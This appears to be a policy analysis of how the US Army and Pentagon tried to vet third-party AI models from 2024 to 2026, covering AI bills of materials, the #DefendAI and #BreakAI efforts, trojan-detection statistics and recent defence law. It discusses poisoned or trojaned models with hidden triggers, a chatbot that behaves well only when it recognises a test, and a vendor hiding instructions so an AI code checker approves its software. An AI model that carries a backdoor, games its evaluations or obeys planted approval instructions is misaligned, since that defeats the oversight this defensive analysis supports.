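The Army also cannot count on recovering the missing facts later. Many details of a model's training "can only be reliably captured during training or build time", according to Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security*, a project description from the research arm of one of Linchpin's first contractors. If the vendor of the vehicle model did not record which release of the public collection it used, a tester cannot simply find out by inspecting the weights.

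At the briefing where Bang announced the summary card, Patel was still asking "how was that original model trained, who touched that model". He was confident that the Army knew who contributed to open-source projects, the public software and models that anyone can help to write. This was optimistic, since *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), cites a serious attack on open-source software by a contributor whose identity is still unknown.

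By retreating, the Army gave up the chance to trace bad data quickly, and perhaps some influence over what vendors recorded while training their models. It did not lose a working defence, since nobody had an agreed format or the tools to fill it in.

As a compromise, the Army could have required vendors to keep the records themselves and answer questions when a problem came to light. The vehicle model's maker would then have had to say whether it had used release 5, but not reveal its settings or its other data. Friedman and Leiserson propose this as a starting point for government contracts. It addresses most of the trade-secret objection, though the buyer has to trust that the records exist and are accurate. The Army would have good reason to insist on seeing the records for a model that helps choose targets.

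### AI BOMs in 2026

By June 2026 companies were selling tools to produce AI BOMs, and Friedman and Leiserson knew of more than one major contractor that claimed to use them internally. Both common SBOM formats could describe models and data sets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes extending one of them, SPDX. But there was still no agreement on the minimum contents of an AI BOM. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies had published a list of 48 items and stated that none was mandatory.

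Friedman, who had led the US government's work on SBOMs, and Leiserson suggest 21 items to start the discussion, 12 about data and nine about models. They want industry and government to agree on the minimum before any agency demands full AI BOMs, because different rules for each customer would raise costs and strengthen companies' opposition.

They admit that the lists do little "in and of themselves" to make a customer safer. They concede that the biggest AI developers treat training data as a trade secret, so the lists will often lack the origin of the data for the most widely used models. They propose recording each gap as a "known unknown". That would be useful to the Army, but it would not overcome the objection that defeated Bang.

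The Pentagon had no standard of its own for an AI bill of materials (AI BOM) in April 2026, when Courtney (2026), a Navy officer, proposed one in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. The proposed standard would include the results of simulated attacks and the government's rights to use each component. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) that June would go further by requiring contractors to submit a bill of materials covering software, data and hardware before winning or renewing a contract, and to supply an updated one within 48 hours of a request.

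The Department of War's Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September 2026 and is binding across the department, formerly the Department of Defense. It requires an SBOM for all software the department develops, buys or operates, including commercial products and cloud services. It also requires a verifiable record of where software came from and who handled it. Early research and prototypes are exempt until they move into acquisition or operational use.

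The instruction does not clearly extend these rules to AI models. Its definition of software covers computer programs and the material needed to produce them, including algorithms and formulas, but does not mention weights or training data. The program that runs the vehicle model would plainly need an SBOM. If the department also counts the weights as software, the record of who handled them could help expose someone who swapped the model file on its way to the Army. The definition is much harder to apply to the training photographs.

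A paragraph headed "AI Component Transparency" looks more promising because it requires a record of "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". But it is in a section on AI in software development, which is mostly about programmers using AI to write code. The most natural reading is that a contractor that used a chatbot to write the drone's software would have to name the chatbot, but the maker of the vehicle model would not have to disclose which photographs it used. The department could read the paragraph more broadly, since it also mentions tracing "AI-driven components". For now, a program manager who wants to know where the photographs came from would be wise to make that disclosure a contract requirement.

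## How was the Army to decide which models were safe to field?

Whether a program manager should use a model depends partly on the job, so even a full record of where the model came from would not have settled the question. A mistake that wastes a clerk's afternoon in one system could kill people in another. Bang's second remedy, the AI Layered Defense Framework, started from this difference. He and Swanson presented it on 22 May 2024 under the label #DefendAI, a name that officials said ChatGPT had suggested. A later Breaking Defense article puts the announcement in June, but Breaking Defense had covered the presentation in May, and Patel and Anderson had included the framework in their April slides as part of that year's plan. The June date may come from *Army leverages Army SBIR and xTech prize competitions to secure AI pipeline* (Volkwine, 2024), an Army article of 7 June that described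 an "initial" version.

### Risk levels and layers

The May diagram was an upside-down pyramid, with high risk at the top and low risk at the bottom. Weapons and tactical systems were high risk, because an error or a hidden weakness could kill people, and they would need controls designed for the particular use. Medium-risk systems were business systems, such as accounting and personnel management, and public-facing systems, such as websites. For these, the Army hoped to reuse the same controls across many similar models. Low-risk systems were cut off from wider networks or open only to people inside the department. They might need only light controls of the kind already built into Project Linchpin.

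On 31 July the Army issued a request for information on the first version, with comments due by the end of August. According to Federal News Network, Bang told a conference that month that his office had identified about 30 types of risk or attack and about 60 controls, and he asked companies to find the gaps. These totals do not show how well the list covered the dangers, because one control can address several risks and one risk may need several controls. To counter poisoned data, for instance, the Army might check where the photographs came from, search them for oddities and test the finished model, and that test might also catch a trojan.

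In December 2024 Swanson described the framework as three layers. Layer 1 covers tools of broad value that could do little harm if an enemy compromised them. Layer 2 covers software of strategic value to fewer users, and Layer 3 covers models that the Army cannot allow to be compromised. Every model would get the basic controls of Layer 1, and more critical models would get further layers of controls.

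These versions seem to run in opposite directions. The May diagram had weapons at the top. In August Bang said the Army could "set more risk at the top" of the pyramid and wanted less risk and more controls lower down, which would put weapons at the bottom. His description fits Swanson's numbering if Layer 1 is the wide top, where every model starts, and Layer 3 is the narrow point. The Army may have rearranged the diagram over the summer, or Bang may have used "risk" to mean how much the Army would tolerate, while the May labels meant the damage a failure could do. In all three versions, models need more controls when the consequences of failure are worse.

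### A lunch app, a personnel system and a strike drone

Swanson used two examples, a navigation app that finds somewhere to eat and a drone that carries out an attack. The table adds a personnel system and shows roughly where each would fall.

| System | May 2024 level | December 2024 layer | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch-finding app | Low if isolated or internal, otherwise probably medium | Layer 1 | Basic |
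| Personnel system | Medium | Probably Layer 2 | Basic, plus controls shared with similar systems |
| Strike drone | High | Almost certainly Layer 3 | All of the above, plus controls designed for the drone |

The program manager has to rate how soldiers use the lunch app as well as the app itself. If a café poisons the data to draw customers from a rival, a soldier walks further for coffee, and the Army would waste money by guarding against that. But on the phones of a unit near the front, a compromised app could reveal where the unit is. The app also probably uses public maps and an internet connection, so the May version might have put it in the medium level with other outward-facing systems.

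Personnel management was one of the May examples of medium risk. It fits Layer 2 less well, because every soldier has a personnel file and Swanson reserved that layer for software with fewer users. A poisoned model that helped rank officers for promotion would not kill anyone, but it could damage careers for years before anyone noticed. A reasonable defence would be to use controls the Army had already developed for other office systems, such as comparing a sample of the model's rankings with human ones.

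Swanson's drone has to continue its attack after the enemy jams its communications. It relies on the data it carries to navigate, identify targets and decide when to engage, so no operator would see it label a tank as a car and intervene. Sensible extra controls would include a trojan scan, trials with unusual markings on vehicles and a second sensor to check the first. Swanson did not say which controls the Army would require.

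Swanson said program managers would choose them, using the framework as a toolkit to "self-assess" their systems. This is a weak point because program managers also answer for cost and schedule, and she acknowledged that every control adds expense and time. A manager who is running late has a reason to argue that a system belongs in a lower layer, and Swanson's article does not mention an independent check on the rating.

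### Accepting the remaining risk

"We're just trying to reduce the risk," Bang said of these measures in May 2024, adding that there would be some risk in everything. Commanders would use the framework to see what risk remained, then decide whether to accept it in a weapon or require more controls. In October, Bang said the Army might approve one model for a weapon system and another only for a business system, according to MeriTalk.

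Suppose again that 1 model in 100 contains a trojan and that a scanner misclassifies 6 per cent of both clean and trojaned models. If a model passes the scan, the chance that it contains a trojan falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,550. A commander might well accept that risk for a drone that would keep soldiers out of danger. But the 1 in 100 is invented, and nobody has a reliable figure to replace it, so the commander would be accepting a risk of unknown size.

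Somebody also has to weigh the risk of trojans for the whole Army, rather than leaving it to individual commanders, because a trojan can make many systems fail at once. If one drone in 1,550 has an ordinary fault such as a bad motor, the Army loses one drone, but if 500 drones carry the same trojaned model, all of them could fail on the day the enemy uses the trigger.

Swanson argued for accepting some risk because controls should be proportionate to what they protect. Fitting a bank vault's lock to a child's piggy bank would waste money. She wanted the fewest controls that would reduce risk to a reasonable level. More questionably, she defined risk as the chance of failing to achieve an Army objective, and wrote that harm or injury has "to be tolerated at some level". On that definition, a model that endangers bystanders is a risk only if protecting them is one of the objectives. The laws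 of war oblige the Army to treat it as one, but a toolkit for program managers ought to make this explicit.

### Can the checks be fast?

Bang wanted software to do as much of the checking as possible. "The intent is to automate all this," he told contractors in May 2024. The aim was for the Army to adopt their algorithms faster than it could with written checklists and overworked staff. He pointed them to a prize competition for small companies, already under way. Two of its three topics were automated management of AI risk and robust testing of AI.

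The Army can field models quickly and still scrutinize them when the checks are quick to repeat. A computer can confirm in seconds that a model file matches the approved copy, and a trojan scanner such as ODSCAN needs only minutes. Automating these checks could even improve scrutiny, because the Army could run them on every new version. They might be enough for the lunch app.

They would not be enough for the strike drone. Engineers would have to work out how an enemy might attack that drone, and crews would have to fly it against realistic targets. The May presentation called for controls designed for each high-risk use, which are the hardest kind to automate. So automation could save the most time on the least important systems. This would make the Army safer only if it spent some of that time on weapons, and Bang did not say whether it would.

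### #BreakAI and the limits of testing

In August 2024 Bang announced #BreakAI, which was about how to test AI. He asked how the Army could test a system whose behaviour nobody knew in advance, especially as the field moved towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), software with broadly human abilities. In October he explained the difficulty by saying that "software is deterministic" while "algorithms are probabilistic".

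The contrast is a little misleading, because the vehicle model in the drone example will normally give the same answer each time it receives the same picture. But it has no written rule for recognising tanks that a tester could read and check, so a correct answer on one picture does not guarantee a correct answer on the next. Chatbots have a further problem, which is that they usually choose their words partly at random. The Army faced both problems in 2024, and neither depends on AGI.

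Swanson set a higher goal for #BreakAI than Bang's principle allowed. She said the Army should be "totally confident" that its models would give soldiers the right answer. Testing cannot provide that confidence, as a hypothetical numerical example shows.

Suppose testers show the vehicle model 3,000 randomly chosen pictures and it labels every one correctly. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a model that labelled 10,000 vehicles a day would get about ten wrong. The bound holds only for inputs similar to those in the test. If all the pictures came from a dry summer, the testers would learn little about how the model performs in snow. Testing with 3,000 live drone flights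 would also cost much more than testing with 3,000 pictures.

A trojan is much harder to find this way. If its trigger occurs by chance in one input in a million, 100,000 random tests have about a 9.5 per cent chance of including it. Testers would need about three million tests to raise the chance to 95 per cent. But the enemy can paint the trigger on every tank, so a failure too rare to show up in testing could happen in every engagement.

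Testers therefore have to look for weaknesses as an attacker would. Courtney found in April 2026 that the Pentagon's manual for testing AI did not require this. The Pentagon's rules for securing AI were separate, so a model could pass its operational tests and still be open to deliberate attack. He proposed making attack testing a stage that every AI programme must pass. Even then, a chatbot's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use if it can recognise that it is being tested.

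In January 2026 the Army paid for a prototype tool to study unpredictable behaviour in AI, called Generative Unwanted Activity Recognition and Defense (GUARD). DefenseScoop's *Army moves to assess AI's ‘unpredictable behaviors’ and safeguard autonomous systems* reported that the agreement was worth up to about $6.3 million. Battelle, a research organisation, was to develop the tool, and another firm was to manage the contract. The software would turn an autonomous system's behaviour into a graph linking inputs to actions and events. An analyst might then trace why a drone circled the wrong building, or spot a dangerous sequence before a field test. The Army also wanted to use GUARD to produce "risk profiles" of AI systems.

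This comes close to answering Bang's question, though the report on the contract does not connect it with #BreakAI. A graph of observed behaviour would not include a trigger that never appeared. GUARD was also supposed to use methods for explaining a model's inner workings, which might help find such a trigger. The Army does not appear to have published any results.

### #CounterAI

Bang and Swanson announced #CounterAI, which concerned enemies' use of AI, on the same day as #BreakAI, but they distinguished it from #DefendAI differently. According to Breaking Defense, Swanson said #CounterAI focused on threats from adversaries, while #DefendAI was for weeding out problems that might naturally come with an outside model. But most of the risks Bang listed in outside models were attacks. He said the Army needed #CounterAI "if our enemies are going to use that against us", and he was also thinking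 about how to beat an enemy's countermeasures.

A trojan that an enemy has planted in a company's model would seem to belong to #CounterAI on Swanson's account but to #DefendAI on Bang's. By December Swanson had moved closer to Bang, writing that the framework was for "mitigating adversarial risks" and giving data poisoning as an example. Osborn made the distinction even less clear by discussing counter-AI under the heading "Defend AI", although the heading was the reporter's, not Bang's.

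The boundary mattered because the Army planned to be much more secretive about #CounterAI. Swanson said the Army would share some of what it learned but would not tell adversaries how it planned to counter them. If trojans fell under #CounterAI, the companies whose models were at risk might not learn what the Army had found.

### What became of the framework?

In her December 2024 article, Swanson wrote that her office was still "building" the framework. The Army does not appear to have published a finished version, and no program manager has publicly described using it. It may have circulated internally, since Swanson directed readers to a site that requires a military identity card. The Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide*, which is for all the services, covers some of the same topics. It instructs the owners of AI systems to adapt their security controls to each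 system, from purchase to disposal.

Congress then made a similar approach compulsory for the whole department. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence law that took effect on 18 December 2025, gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to put in place a security policy for AI. The policy has to cover threats including tampering with models, attacks through suppliers and malicious instructions to chatbots. The secretary also had to report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on how well the department was protecting its AI.

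U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is closer to #DefendAI. It requires a framework in which security is proportional to the harm that theft of or tampering with a system could cause. The framework must address data poisoning and insider threats, and the department must oblige contractors to meet its requirements. The definition of AI technology includes a model's weights and the data used to develop it, so a company that made the Army's vehicle model could have to protect its training photographs as well as its code. This duty would not require the company to disclose where the photographs came from.

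The resemblance to Bang's framework does not show that he influenced the law. Neither section mentions the Army's work, and Congress told the department to draw on existing cybersecurity standards, which commonly match protection to risk.

### The order to move faster

Three weeks after the law took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that prioritised speed instead. The Department of War (2026) memorandum of 9 January called for the latest AI models to reach the military within 30 days of their public release. It listed testing and network approvals among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

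The board cannot waive Sections 1512 and 1513, because they are statutes. It could presumably waive #DefendAI, a framework that existed only as Army policy. The 30-day rule targeted leading commercial models, such as those behind chatbots, and its effect on a specialised vehicle detector is less clear.

Commentators disagree on how far the law and the order conflict. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, thought Congress and the Pentagon broadly agreed on cybersecurity, though the department was more tolerant of risk in other respects. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, were more worried because Section 1513 directs the department to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. They expected Hegseth's preference for speed to prevail unless Congress watched closely.

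Later events give their worry some support. Congress wanted the new framework to build on existing schemes, including one that certifies contractors' cybersecurity. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended that scheme's next phase while it looked for ways to reduce the burden on companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The law required an update on Section 1513 by 16 June but sets no deadline for finishing the framework. The department does not appear to have published the framework, the Section 1512 policy or the August report, though it may have completed some of them, since the update and the report go to congressional committees.

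A separate provision, Section 1533, requires the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. An office chatbot would qualify, but a targeting model with a few dozen operators might not, which is almost the reverse of #DefendAI's priorities. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements for large AI contractors in October 2026.

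The department has moved more slowly than Hegseth wanted. Courtney found that approval to run software on military networks routinely took three to six months or longer, and that the Army needed a separate assessment before a model approved for its office network could go to the field. The Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to its own AI portal only on 31 August 2026, almost eight months after the order (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Courtney proposed a certificate with three tiers: an automated check within 72 hours for office tools, a 15-day review for tools that support missions, and full testing for weapons. This would let the department meet its deadline for most chatbots without rushing the testing of a strike drone.

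### Project Gatekeeper

The Army's newest attempt to speed up approvals is Project Gatekeeper, which comes from its chief information officer, not Bang's old office. Companies upload their software to an isolated environment, where automated tools check it and return the results. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* that the project would start on 23 October 2026 and aim to approve software within minutes instead of months. Officials said they were not lowering the security requirements. Gabe Chiulli, the acting chief information officer, said the Army did not have enough people to examine every product, according to GovCIO's *Army is Launching AI-Powered, Commercial-Facing DevSecOps Platform*.

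This is the kind of automation Bang wanted, but the project checks program code. Finding a flaw in the code that runs the vehicle model is useful, but it would not reveal a trojan in the model's weights. Companies can also submit software before they have a contract, when nobody may know whether the Army will use it in an office or a weapon. Under #DefendAI, the intended use determined how much checking a model needed.

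Chiulli said in November that the Army would also begin using AI models for some of the checking in the next quarter, starting with OpenAI's (Harper, 2026, *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper*). He wanted to proceed cautiously and use AI only where existing tools fell short. That caution is sensible because the checker would itself be a third-party algorithm. A hostile vendor could hide instructions in its code to get the checker to approve it, which is one of the attacks that Section 1512 requires the department to guard against.
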